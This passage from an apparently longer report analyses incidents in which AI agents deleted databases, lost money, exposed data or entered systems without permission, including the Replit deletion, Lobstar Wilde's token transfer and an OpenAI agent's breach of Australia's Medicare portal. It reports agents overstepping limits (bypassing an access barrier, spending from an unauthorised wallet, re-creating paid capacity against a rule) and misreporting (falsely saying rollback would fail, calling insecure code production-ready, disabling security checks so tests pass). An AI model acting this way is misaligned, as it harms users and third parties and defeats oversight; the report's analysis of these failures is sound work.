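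When Lemkin asked whether he could get the data back, the agent told him that Replit's rollback function would not work in this case. He tried it anyway, or something close to it, and recovered the data by hand. If he had believed the agent, he might have spent weeks collecting the records again, or given them up. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's answer.

The details come mostly from Lemkin's own posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. According to The Stack, he also said that Replit had backups and offered a one-click restore for the whole project. Replit then began automatically separating development databases from production ones. SaaStr later concluded in a review that this separation would have prevented the deletion.

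Some records of the case still wrongly describe the data loss as permanent. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, an entry in a public incident monitor, mentions "permanent data loss" in a passage labeled as AI-generated. Fortune's account, which includes an interview with Lemkin, contradicts this and is the better source.

### Amazon's Kiro and the 13 hours

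An agent can also stop a service without destroying any data. The Financial Times reported in 2026 that this had happened at Amazon. According to Reuters' summary in The Standard, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's programming agent, make certain changes in mid-December 2025. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours. The Financial Times also described a second outage involving Amazon's AI tools. Its account came from four unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to The Decoder.

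Amazon publicly rejected the story the same day. In a post quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*, it blamed "user error — specifically misconfigured access controls — not AI". It said the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". Cost Explorer shows customers what they are spending on AWS, so losing it for half a day is an annoyance but doesn't stop their own businesses, as losing the servers would have.

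Amazon and its employees both describe an agent, or at least an engineer using one, with more access than the job called for. In the Financial Times' text, reposted as *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees say that AI tools had the same permissions as the engineer using them, and that the engineers in these cases did not need a second person's approval. Amazon says in the same text that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". In its quoted statements, Amazon disputes the cause of the interruption but does not deny that Kiro made the change.

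Whether this was a user error or an AI error depends on what one assumes about agents. If they will sometimes rebuild a system that needed only a small fix, the fault lies in the permissions. Amazon has commercial reasons to prefer that explanation. It sells Kiro to customers, and Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) reports that the company had set a goal for 80 percent of its staff to use Kiro weekly. The unnamed employees may have had their own reasons for their account. Without Amazon's internal review, outsiders can't tell how much of the 13 hours was due to the agent.

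### The age of the copy and the time to restore it

The four cases compare as follows.

| Case | Permission | Trigger | Backup | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Token for the whole Railway account | Credential mismatch in staging | Recent backups in the same volume; older copy from three months before | Old copy in use within about a day; full data back within about three days | Crane and Abdelwahab; the trigger on Crane's word |
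| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Terraform control of live systems | Clean-up with the wrong state file | Snapshots deleted with the database; AWS held a hidden one | Data back after about 24 hours | Grigorev's word |
| Replit and SaaStr, July 2025 | Access to the live database during a freeze | Empty query results, by the agent's account | Working rollback, which the agent said would fail | Data recovered | Lemkin's posts; Masad confirms the deletion |
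| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | The engineer's own broad permissions | Changes that engineers let the agent make | No data loss reported | 13 hours' interruption, or a "brief" one according to Amazon | Four unnamed people; Amazon disputes the cause |

The age of the newest copy that the deletion could not reach, and the time it took to get that copy running, explain why some of these four accidents hurt more than others better than permissions or the size of the deletion do. Permissions were too broad in all four. Grigorev lost an entire production system, yet his data was complete again a day later.

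The same deletion by an agent can take hours or months to repair, depending on the age of the newest surviving copy of the data. As an invented example, suppose a rental firm takes 40 bookings a day, and an employee needs ten minutes to rebuild each one from emails and payment records. If the copy is from last night, the firm has at most 40 bookings to rebuild, which takes just under seven hours. If the copy is 90 days old, the firm has 3,600 bookings to rebuild, which takes 600 hours, or 15 weeks for one full-time employee.

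That sum applies only if someone can rebuild the records. PocketOS's customers could work from Stripe, calendars and email. Grigorev had begun planning how to rescue the current course, but he expected to lose the older courses' data permanently because he had no other source for the students' work. Without a copy or another source, nobody can rebuild the data, and that loss could well put a company out of business if its product is its customers' records.

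The harm from an outage depends on when it happens as well as how long it lasts. A rental firm can manage for an hour without its software by using the telephone and paper. Getting through a Saturday of arriving customers that way is much harder, and after a week some of the firms would have been looking for another supplier. Even a badly outdated backup can shorten the outage. Crane's three-month-old backup let his customers resume work while Railway was still searching for a better copy, well before the missing data was restored.

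None of these four accidents destroyed a business, but in two of them the owner was rescued by a copy of the data that he had not known he could count on. Crane and Grigorev both believed they had recent backups, then found that the action that deleted the database had deleted the backups too. In each case the host held another copy, which the owner could not see. One man waited several hours, and the other more than a day, without knowing whether he would get his data back.

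A host won't always have such a copy. On 7 May 2026, less than two weeks after the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer accidentally replaced a database volume, with no agent involved. In *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026), the customer wrote that all production data was gone and asked whether Railway had a snapshot. The reply was that customers have to turn on backups themselves, and that the new 48-hour grace period covers deleted volumes but not wiped ones.

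A copy therefore counts as independent only if the credential that can delete the original cannot also delete the copy. Railway's volume backups and the automatic snapshots at AWS both failed that test, although they would have helped against a corrupted table or a bad software update. The time to restore is harder to know in advance. Grigorev had daily snapshots and knew how to use the tools, but on the evening of 26 February he still could not have said whether recovery would take an hour or a day, because he had never tried a full restore.

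## When the action moves or spends money

A company can't undo a payment by restoring a backup, as it can with a database. Once money has reached someone else, getting it back depends on the recipient and the rules of the payment system. An agent can lose a large sum in one transfer, or a small sum every month until someone notices the charge.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

The AI agent Lobstar Wilde ran on OpenClaw, the same software as Summer Yue's email agent. It had its own X account and its own wallet, the software and key that control a holding of cryptocurrency. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, OpenAI employee Nik Pash developed the agent and launched it on 20 February 2026. He gave it $50,000 worth of SOL, the Solana blockchain's currency, and the goal of becoming a millionaire. Two days later, it tried to give a stranger about $300 but gave away tokens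 with a stated value of several hundred thousand dollars.

The tokens had cost Pash nothing. Strangers had created a cryptocurrency called LOBSTAR, named after the agent, and sent 5% of the supply to its wallet. The agent had also fallen into a routine of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR and sending it to people who begged for money on X. Pash tells the rest under the name pashpashpash, in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*:

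1. The agent's session crashed. One tool call contained a tool name longer than the 200 characters that the model's provider accepts. The faulty call stayed in the conversation, so the provider rejected every later request too.
2. Pash tried compaction, which failed for the same reason, because the model has to write the summary. OpenClaw normally prompts the agent to save important facts to disk before compaction, but a crash does not trigger that step. He had to open a new session.
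3. The files on disk survived, including the description of the agent's personality, its long-term notes and its daily notes. The new session loaded them automatically. But the agent had never written down that its wallet held about 52 million LOBSTAR.
4. Pash told the agent to catch up by reading its earlier conversations. It picked up the routine of sending tokens to beggars, but not the size of its own holding.
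5. An X user asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR to send him.
6. It checked its balance after the purchase, found 52 million tokens, treated all of them as the purchase and sent the lot.

Pash traces the loss to the crash and the missing save, which explains why nothing in the agent's context contradicted the figure of 52 million. But the agent did not need to remember its balance, because the blockchain, a shared public ledger of who holds what, recorded it. If the agent had checked the balance before the purchase as well as after, it could have subtracted one from the other to get the amount it had bought. Better memory would have helped, but a payment tool that calculates the difference itself would be safer, because it would still work after a crash.

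### Whole balance or wrong decimal

Observers on X attributed the transfer to a decimal error instead. Software usually stores token amounts as whole numbers of a very small unit and has to divide by a fixed power of ten to get the amount people see. An error of three decimal places makes the amount a thousand times too large or too small. HODL FM reproduces a post by a user called Branch, who argued that the agent had meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but sent 52.439 million.

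The size of the transfer counts against a simple decimal error. Coin360, whose article favours the decimal theory, reports that blockchain records show the wallet's full balance left in one transfer. If the agent had worked out the right amount and then misplaced the decimal point, the wrong amount would have had to match the wallet's balance by chance, a coincidence that Pash's explanation does not require.

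A second version of the decimal theory is harder to dismiss. According to ForkLog, Branch thought the agent had misread the raw figure a tool returned. If that figure was the balance and the agent read it as about 52,000 tokens, that amount would have looked right for a $300 purchase, and sending "all of it" would have seemed correct. This would also explain why the agent did not notice that $300 could not have bought 52 million tokens. Even then, the agent would have mistaken its whole balance for its latest purchase.

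The evidence therefore favours Pash's account of the main error, though a decimal error may have contributed to it. The exact text of the balance check and the transfer order would probably settle the matter, but his account doesn't include it. SolanaFloor reports that some traders suspected a publicity stunt. Nothing published supports this, but the agent's wallet did profit from the attention.

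### What the tokens were worth

Published values for the gift range from about $250,000 to $450,000. ITC.ua's *Криптовалютний ШІ-агент помилково подарував жебраку $442 000 замість $350 у токенах Lobstar* reports that the tokens were worth about $250,000 when the agent sent them and rose to about $442,000 after the story spread. SolanaFloor puts their value at the time of the transfer at about $441,000, and Pash rounds it to $450,000. ITC.ua's account is more convincing because the agent mentioned "a quarter million dollars" in a post soon after the transfer.

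All of these figures are nominal, meaning the number of tokens multiplied by the latest price, which may come from a trade of a few hundred dollars. The recipient sold everything within about 15 minutes and reportedly got around $40,000. ForkLog explains that buyers were offering little money, so his own sale drove the price down.

The arithmetic of a thin market makes such a gap unsurprising. Many new tokens trade against a pool, a program that holds a stock of the token and a stock of money and sets the price from the ratio between them. In a common design, the two stocks multiplied together stay constant. If the pool holds *x* tokens and *y* dollars, a person who sells *s* tokens receives, before fees:

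*payout = y × s / (x + s)*

In a hypothetical pool of 10 million tokens and $50,000, each token is priced at half a cent. Selling 60,000 tokens, worth $300 at that price, brings in about $298, so the quoted price is accurate for small trades. Selling 50 million tokens, worth $250,000 at the same price, brings in only about $41,700 and lowers the price by 97%. The pool can't pay out more than the $50,000 it holds, however many tokens are sold. An exchange that matches individual buyers and sellers has a similar problem, because a large seller soon uses up the best offers and has to accept worse ones.

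The recipient's $40,000 is the best available evidence of Pash's realised loss. A slower sale might have raised more, or the price might have collapsed first. Later prices are a poor guide because the accident itself made LOBSTAR famous; SolanaFloor later valued the same tokens at almost $550,000. Pash says that trading fees then took the wallet from the $50,000 he had put in to over $300,000, but a company that pays a supplier twice can't expect to earn the money back through publicity.

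A serious error can also cause only a small loss. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI research model that had to update a crypto trading app on 26 June. The model needed tokens to pay fees on Sepolia, a test network for the Ethereum blockchain. When it could not get free ones, it spent tokens from a wallet it had no permission to use. Those tokens had little real-world value, so the loss was small, but the same shortcut would have spent real money if the model had held the key to a wallet with real funds.

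### Which payments a sender can take back

Lobstar Wilde's tokens were beyond recall as soon as the network confirmed the transfer. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, an entry in its public incident monitor, lists irreversible blockchain transactions among the risks of the case. The text is AI-generated but correct on this point. Other ways of paying give the sender more time. Details differ by country, payment network and contract, but the usual pattern is this:

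| Payment | How the sender can get the money back | Usual recovery window |
|---|---|---|
| Card | The seller refunds it, or the card issuer accepts a dispute on a recognised ground such as a duplicate charge | Often several months for a dispute |
| Ordinary bank transfer | The sender cancels it before the bank processes it; afterwards the bank can ask for it back, and some systems allow reversals for certain errors | Hours before processing, then often a few working days |
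| Instant payment | The recipient agrees to return it | Almost none, since the money arrives within seconds |
| Blockchain transfer | The recipient sends it back | None after the network confirms it, usually within seconds or minutes |

Even card payments are harder to reverse than the table suggests. Card disputes mostly cover fraud and sellers who charge the wrong amount or fail to deliver. If an agent orders 40 office chairs when its user wanted four, the seller has done nothing wrong, and the user may have to rely on the seller's returns policy. How much, if anything, the bank must reimburse depends on its terms and local law.

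A recovery window also helps little if the recipient moves the funds before the sender asks for them back, as can happen after a mistaken bank transfer. The man who received the LOBSTAR tokens took about 15 minutes to sell them.

A trader who has bought the wrong shares usually gets rid of them by selling at the current market price, and recovers the original money only if that price hasn't fallen since the purchase.

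### A database at $375 a month

Some mistakes cost too little at a time for anyone to notice. In one of the GitHub cases that Al Hasan and Biswas collected, a developer told Claude Code to set up cloud services on Microsoft's Azure for a small development dataset of 35 megabytes. The agent did not check the data's size, the prices of the different service levels or which services the developer already had. It chose a database built for large companies, at $375 a month, and duplicated existing services without warning the developer about the cost.

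The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill. The database accounted for $2,250 of it, so the duplicates probably made up most of the rest. The right set-up would have cost about $30. The mistake cost an average of $395 a month, so catching it on the first monthly bill would have avoided five-sixths of the loss.

An error like this is hard to notice. The database works, perhaps better than it needs to, so nobody complains. The agent has completed the task and has no reason to return to it. The monthly charge may be too small for anyone to question, especially on a company bill with hundreds of other lines.

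Automatic alerts can miss it too, because they often compare this month's spending with last month's. Turbo360's guide to managing Azure costs describes a customer who overpaid by about $990 a month for more than six months, on databases that should have cost around $10 a month each. No alert went off because the excess had become part of normal spending. Turbo360 has a commercial interest in such stories, and this mistake wasn't an agent's, but an alert of this kind would miss an agent's overspending in the same way. An alert tied to the expected cost works better. The excess on the GitHub developer's account was $395 a month, or about $13 a day, so it would have used up a fixed monthly budget of $10 on the first day.

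A written rule about cost may not stop an agent from spending money. A developer who blogs as khanmjk (2026) designed an app to run within the free allowance of an Azure database, with its ten containers of data sharing one allotment of capacity. The project had a zero-cost rule, and one feature had already been rejected for breaking it. An agent still set up paid, dedicated capacity, and did so again after khanmjk corrected it. Both times khanmjk had to find the change and undo it by hand.

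Al Hasan and Biswas labelled only two of their 547 incidents as overprovisioning, which means paying for more capacity than a task needs. The problem could be rare, or few people may notice and report it.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

No AI agent is publicly known to have lost as much money as Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, lost through a software failure on 1 August 2012. The software followed fixed instructions and contained no language model. The case shows how much an automated error can cost when a system acts at full speed and nothing stops it, but it is no guide to how often AI agents make mistakes.

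The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones for the exchanges. The router still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares already traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

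In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no rule requiring it.

When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server ran Power Peg. Because Power Peg no longer counted how much of each order had been filled, it kept sending orders for customers whose requests were already complete. While handling 212 customer orders, the router sent millions of orders to the market and made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. After 45 minutes, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted stock and sold about $3.15 billion of stock, most of which it did not own. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for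 each minute the router had run.

Knight had a warning before any of this. From about 8 am, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

The first attempts to fix the fault made the loss worse. While the router was still trading, Knight's technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. The switch then activated Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the losses growing even before anyone understood the fault.

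Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, according to the SEC (2013). It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss.

### Stopping an order before it leaves the firm

The $12 million settled charges under the market access rule, which the SEC had adopted in November 2010. This was the first case it brought under the rule. A broker with direct access to an exchange can send orders faster than any person can check them, so the rule requires automatic controls at the point where orders leave the firm. As the SEC applied it to Knight, the rule called for two kinds of limit:

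- a limit on total exposure, which blocks new orders once a customer or the firm itself has passed a credit or capital threshold set in advance;
- a limit on individual orders, which blocks those with an implausible price or size and those that look like duplicates.

The rule also requires brokers to review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year.

Knight had limits, but they could not stop an order. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, which Knight had not connected to the router. At the average pace of that morning, the account's positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Knight's main risk monitor showed trades only after they had happened and relied on a person to notice a problem. It did not display the limits, so the person watching had to remember them.

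Having a rule did not protect Knight. Its compliance department reviewed the controls in 2011 and concluded that they met the requirements, but it had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the router itself went wrong. Knight had also received a smaller warning in October 2011, when a trading desk used leftover test data to set prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that problem but did not look for similar ones elsewhere.

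The rule may well cover some orders from AI agents, because the SEC says it extends to customers who direct their own trading through a broker's access. But it is meant to protect the broker and the market from orders they can't absorb. If an agent with $5,000 buys the wrong company's shares, the order is normal in size and price, so such a check gives the broker no reason to block it.

### What exchanges and brokers let agents do

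Until recently, people who wanted software to trade for them usually had to write a program for it. In 2026 several large firms opened their systems to ordinary customers' agents. The American broker Robinhood (2026) launched two products on 27 May that connect to outside agents through MCP. One is a separate trading account, at first for shares only, where the agent can use only the money the customer deposits. The other is a virtual credit card with a spending limit that only the customer can change. Card purchases need the customer's approval only if the customer turns that setting on.

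Robinhood promises in its announcement that its support staff can review "exactly what you asked the agent to do" if a trade or payment looks wrong. But it says in the disclosures below that it does not supervise or monitor the agents, that an agent's trading may be hard to stop in real time, and that customers assume all risk for the orders. It is also unclear how Robinhood would see the original instruction if the agent runs in another company's app.

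Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, introduced a similar service called Agent OS on 20 August (Binance, 2026). It connects tools such as ChatGPT and Claude Code to market data, account information and trading. A user can assign the agent to a subaccount with its own funds and permissions, and revoke the agent's access at any time. The agent can see the balance of the main account, but not the user's email address or identity documents.

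Some important limits are up to the user. Binance told TechCrunch that it sets no separate ceiling on what an agent may trade or lose, according to Cadena 3's *Binance permite a agentes de IA operar*. The money in the subaccount is in effect the limit. Users also decide whether the agent must ask before each order. Withdrawals from the subaccount are off by default, which would probably have stopped a gift like Lobstar Wilde's, but a series of bad trades could still empty the account.

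Binance can see the orders but not the reasons for them, because the model runs in the user's own app. So a purchase based on a misread balance looks the same to the exchange as one the user wanted, just as the shop's order system could not tell order 4471 from 4417. The OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade*, another AI-generated entry in its monitor, classes the service as a hazard rather than an incident because it found no reports of actual harm.

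Binance's competitors have similar products. According to The Block's *Binance Intelligence*, Kraken released a trading interface for agents in November 2025, OKX offers a kit for agent trading, and Coinbase lets agents trade cryptocurrencies, derivatives and US shares. Coinbase and Binance also support x402, which lets agents pay for data and other services in stablecoins (cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value). Payments can be smaller than a cent. An agent stuck in a loop could make thousands of payments that are too small to attract attention individually and as hard to reverse as any other blockchain transfer.

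Agents still account for a small part of the business. The Information reports that Robinhood's 27.7 million customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July. The Block, citing Binance's research arm, puts automated trades at 3.14% of Binance's volume in the week to 19 October. Daily calls to Binance's MCP server passed one million that month, almost nine times as many as a month earlier. Many of those calls may only look up a price, and none of these firms has published how often an agent places an order that its user did not want.

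## When the action exposes data or enters a system without permission

An agent can disclose a password or a customer list with one ordinary tool call and no attacker involved. A bank can sometimes return a payment and a backup can restore a deleted table, but nobody can undo a disclosure once someone has read the information. The direct loss on the day is often zero. The costs come from working out who could have seen the information, replacing any exposed credentials, and checking whether anyone used what was disclosed.

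### How an exposure happens

Agents copy text from one place to another in nearly every task, and some of that text is secret. Al Hasan and Biswas labelled 44 of their 547 GitHub incidents as secrets leakage. Their example is the agent that searched a developer's computer for credentials while debugging an access error. It exposed the keys to a live system to anyone who could read the logs of an outside service, such as that company's engineers and support staff. Keys can also leak without such a search. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Taming OpenClaw* that legitimate add-ons for the agent often mishandle its settings and expose keys and login tokens while they run.

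Agents can also share files too widely. Suppose a clerk asks an agent to send a supplier the new price list, and the agent instead sends a link that opens the whole folder to anyone who has it. If the folder also holds competitors' contracts, the supplier can read them, and so can anyone who is forwarded the email. Such links can expose data even when no agent has made a mistake. Human Resources Director's *Meta Muse AI stops sharing feature as corporate leaks exposed* (2026) reports that researchers found thousands of shared AI chats in public internet records, some with data on employees' absences. Switching off the sharing feature does not by itself remove copies people have already made.

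An agent sometimes loosens an access rule because the rule blocks its task. Al Hasan and Biswas mention an agent that disabled security logic to make failing tests pass. They use the case to illustrate medium severity, because the system degrades silently. Until someone notices, anyone who can reach the program can access whatever that logic protected. Medium seems low for such a change on a public website, where the worst harm may come months after the report.

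Deng and colleagues show how a vague request can lead to such a change. They asked an OpenClaw agent to do a basic security check. It altered the firewall, which decides which network connections a machine accepts, and stopped services until nobody could reach the system. An agent that can rewrite firewall rules can just as easily open a system to everyone by mistake.

An agent may also enter a system because a credential it found happens to work, as the token at PocketOS did, or because it gets around a limit on its access. In one authorization bypass that Al Hasan and Biswas describe, an agent that was supposed to stay in one folder changed source files in a separate repository that held the product's server code. The owner then had to check code that nobody had asked the agent to touch.

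When an agent reads data in a system it should not have entered, that data becomes part of the conversation, so copies may remain in the log of the software that runs the agent and with the company that runs the model. The owner of the system it entered usually can't inspect or delete either copy.

### Why deleting the copy is not enough

Deleting a leaked key from a log removes one copy. The logging service may have put others in its backups or in an email alert, and someone may already have read it. The key itself still works for anyone who has it. Its owner therefore has to treat it as public and replace it, usually in this order:

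1. Create a new key, preferably with a narrower scope, and install it in every program that used the old one.
2. Disable the old key. Any program that staff overlooked now stops working. If there are signs of misuse, the owner may have to disable the key first and accept an outage.
3. Examine the access log of the system that the key opens, from the moment of exposure to the moment the key stopped working, for requests that the owner's own programs did not make.
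4. Look for anything those requests left behind, such as a new user account, which would keep working after the old key is dead.

If an agent exposes a customer list through a link, the owner cannot replace the names and addresses the way they would replace a leaked key. They can only close the link and try to find out who opened it.

In a hypothetical example, an agent writes the key to a shop's order system into an outside company's log, and the shop finds out 21 days later. Replacing the key takes two hours for each of the six programs that use it. Checking the order system's log takes 20 hours, and writing up the findings takes eight. At €60 an hour, these 40 hours of work cost €2,400, even if nobody misused the key.

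Replacing the key and checking the logs can be worth the cost to the shop even when misuse is unlikely. If there is a 2% chance that someone finds the key and does €500,000 of damage with it, the expected loss is €10,000, about four times the cost of the work. A key that can only read the public product catalogue would not justify 20 hours of log review.

The check also depends on how long the logs are kept. If the order system keeps its access log for only 14 days, the shop can't learn what happened in the first week and has to decide whether to treat its customers' data as disclosed without knowing whether anyone saw it.

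### Advice that an engineer followed at Meta

An agent's mistake can reach a system that the agent itself has no access to, through a person who takes its advice. Meta has confirmed an incident of this kind in March 2026, though most of the detail comes from The Information, which first reported it. The Tech Portal's *Rogue Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data to engineers* (2026) gives this sequence:

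1. An engineer posted a technical question on an internal forum.
2. A colleague asked an in-house agent to analyse the question. The agent posted an answer on the forum without permission.
3. The answer was wrong. The first engineer followed it, and engineers without authorisation could then see large amounts of company data and data related to users.
4. After about two hours, Meta restored the restrictions.

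Meta classed the incident as "Sev 1", its second-highest level of severity. Its spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, gave a milder account in a statement quoted in NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data*, saying that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question" and that better checks by the engineer would have prevented the exposure. This is fair about the data, since a person changed the access, but posting the answer was also an action, and nobody had approved it. Clayton also said that a disclaimer marked the post as automated and that the employee knew it came from a bot, so the label did not prevent the mistake.

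Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, said in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* that the agent needed no privileged access, only a human to trust its output. He has a product to sell, but his point is sound. Anyone listing this agent's permissions would have concluded that the worst it could do was post a bad answer, but the extent of the damage depended on the engineer's permissions.

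Meta also said that "no user data was mishandled", which is consistent with the exposure if it means that nobody misused the data they could see. The Tech Portal reports that Meta found no evidence of exploitation. Meta has not disclosed how many engineers had access or what kind of data was exposed. The exposure was limited to its own employees, whose activity a company can normally trace much more easily than that of outsiders.

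### The Medicare statistics portal

The best-documented case of an agent entering someone else's system involves Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported on 24 September that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal in June and reached public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who disclosed the incident, said the portal held non-sensitive statistics, such as spending figures, and that investigators did not believe the agent had accessed personal information.

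The agent was researching public medical spending for an internal OpenAI test, and nobody had asked it to break in. According to Australian Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles, in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the portal blocked its access to certain information and the agent then got past the barrier. Programming agents similarly make unrequested repairs when they meet an obstacle, but in this case the obstacle was part of a foreign government's system. The model was unreleased and lacked the usual safeguards of public models, so the case is weak evidence of how often a commercial product would do the same.

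The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the access to 18 June. Government papers released in November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarises, put it at 4 to 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. The main dates, in Australian time, were:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
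|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent reaches non-public files |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after a review of old test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline |
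| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
| 24 September | Albanese makes it public |
| 6 October | OpenAI appears before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney |

The portal stayed open for 88 days after the agent got in. OpenAI apparently didn't notice for about 54 days, then knew for another 29 before it emailed the government. The portal was shut down five days after that email. Services Australia could have acted somewhat faster, but OpenAI's delay was much longer.

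### What the two sides dispute

OpenAI told reporters that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The authorities said it had also written files to an internal server, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. In a 10 September email quoted by Information Age, OpenAI acknowledged that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI's public summary therefore left out details it had given Services Australia privately. Even a small written file matters to investigators because they then have to check whether anything else on the server has changed.

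Both sides agree that there is no evidence of access to patient records, but they have been less clear about other government websites. Marles said at first that the agent's contact with three other sites appeared "entirely normal". According to Information Age's chronology, however, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it turned to the Medicare portal. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed access to data, some of it non-public, in at least five federal and state websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

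The sharpest disagreement was about the delay. Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it gave notice was unacceptable. OpenAI first said it had spent the time between August and September "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. At the hearing, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and did not defend the delay. He described the breach as accidental and "not super sophisticated". According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he explained the email by saying that staff had seen a technical problem and looked for technical contacts.

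Kwon said that OpenAI would now notify affected organisations at once, even with partial information, and that it monitors models in real time during tests. He pointed to a later incident that OpenAI had reported to the government of New South Wales within 48 hours. That is much faster than a month, but it also means that another agent had entered a system without permission.

### From an innocent exposure to an attacker's opening

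An attacker who finds a leaked key can use it to get in without exploiting a flaw, and the log entries may look routine. The agent's mistake may have been small and made weeks earlier, but the loss can be as large as the key's permissions allow.

Agents can also create security holes by writing weak code. Al Hasan and Biswas counted 41 incidents of insecure practices, meaning code that works but breaks basic security rules. In one, an agent described its code as ready for production when it contained 16 serious weaknesses that might have let an outsider reach the database. Because such code passes its tests and does what the user wanted, people have little reason to check it again.

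The Medicare agent used an existing weakness, which anyone else who found it before 15 September could have exploited with worse intentions. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said AI had cut the typical time between discovering a weakness and exploiting it from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The article gives no basis for these figures, and they may apply mainly to publicly known weaknesses, which this one was not. Even so, 88 days is a long time to leave a weakness exploitable. Albanese said the evidence so far showed no broader compromise of the network.

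### Paying to find out that nothing happened

Services Australia rated the incident as low in impact but still had to treat it like an attack. Its staff reviewed logs to see whether the agent's activity matched what OpenAI had reported, analysts worked overnight, and a technical team began fixing the portal's code. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, joined the investigation. The researchers and academics who use the portal lost access when it went offline.

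The lack of an alarm made the work harder. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, and that Albanese said the investigation would ask why government systems had missed it. If a system failed to detect one intrusion, the absence of other alerts is weak evidence that there were no others. Investigators have to go back to the raw logs, and a finding of "no evidence of access" rules out only the access those logs would have recorded.

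The search then spread to systems that the agent may never have touched. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that the Home Affairs department ordered a government-wide stocktake of systems by March 2027 to find weaknesses that AI agents could exploit. No published figure gives the total cost to the government. It would be unfair to attribute all of this work to one agent's mistake, since the portal was old and some of the work was overdue.

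By early October, OpenAI put the cost of its review at more than $500,000 a day, or $15 million a month, according to Information Age. It was using some 7,000 dedicated processors to search about 50 petabytes of records for every possible incident of this kind. OpenAI had by then notified more than 100 organisations worldwide, so only a small part of the cost relates to Medicare. The daily figure is about $71 per processor, which suggests it covers mostly computing and leaves out much of the staff time.

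Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches of Australian government websites. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the inquiry that it had found none.

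## When the action breaks a legal duty

Few legal duties mention AI agents. When an agent deletes, changes or discloses something by mistake, regulators look at the organisation that used it, much as they would if an employee had typed the wrong command. One wrong action can get that organisation into legal trouble in three ways:

- The action can itself break a rule. If a personnel agent dismisses an employee when the manager only wanted advice, the dismissal may be unlawful as soon as it takes effect.
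- The action can start a reporting deadline. Nobody may be punished for an accidental deletion, but the organisation may have only hours or days to tell an authority about it.
- The action can reveal that the safeguards were inadequate all along. Knight Capital's penalty was for missing controls, which had broken the rule before the morning of the losses.

An organisation that promptly reports a personal data breach can still face sanctions if weak security allowed it. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) treat failure to report and inadequate security as two separate infringements.

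### Accidental deletion as a data breach

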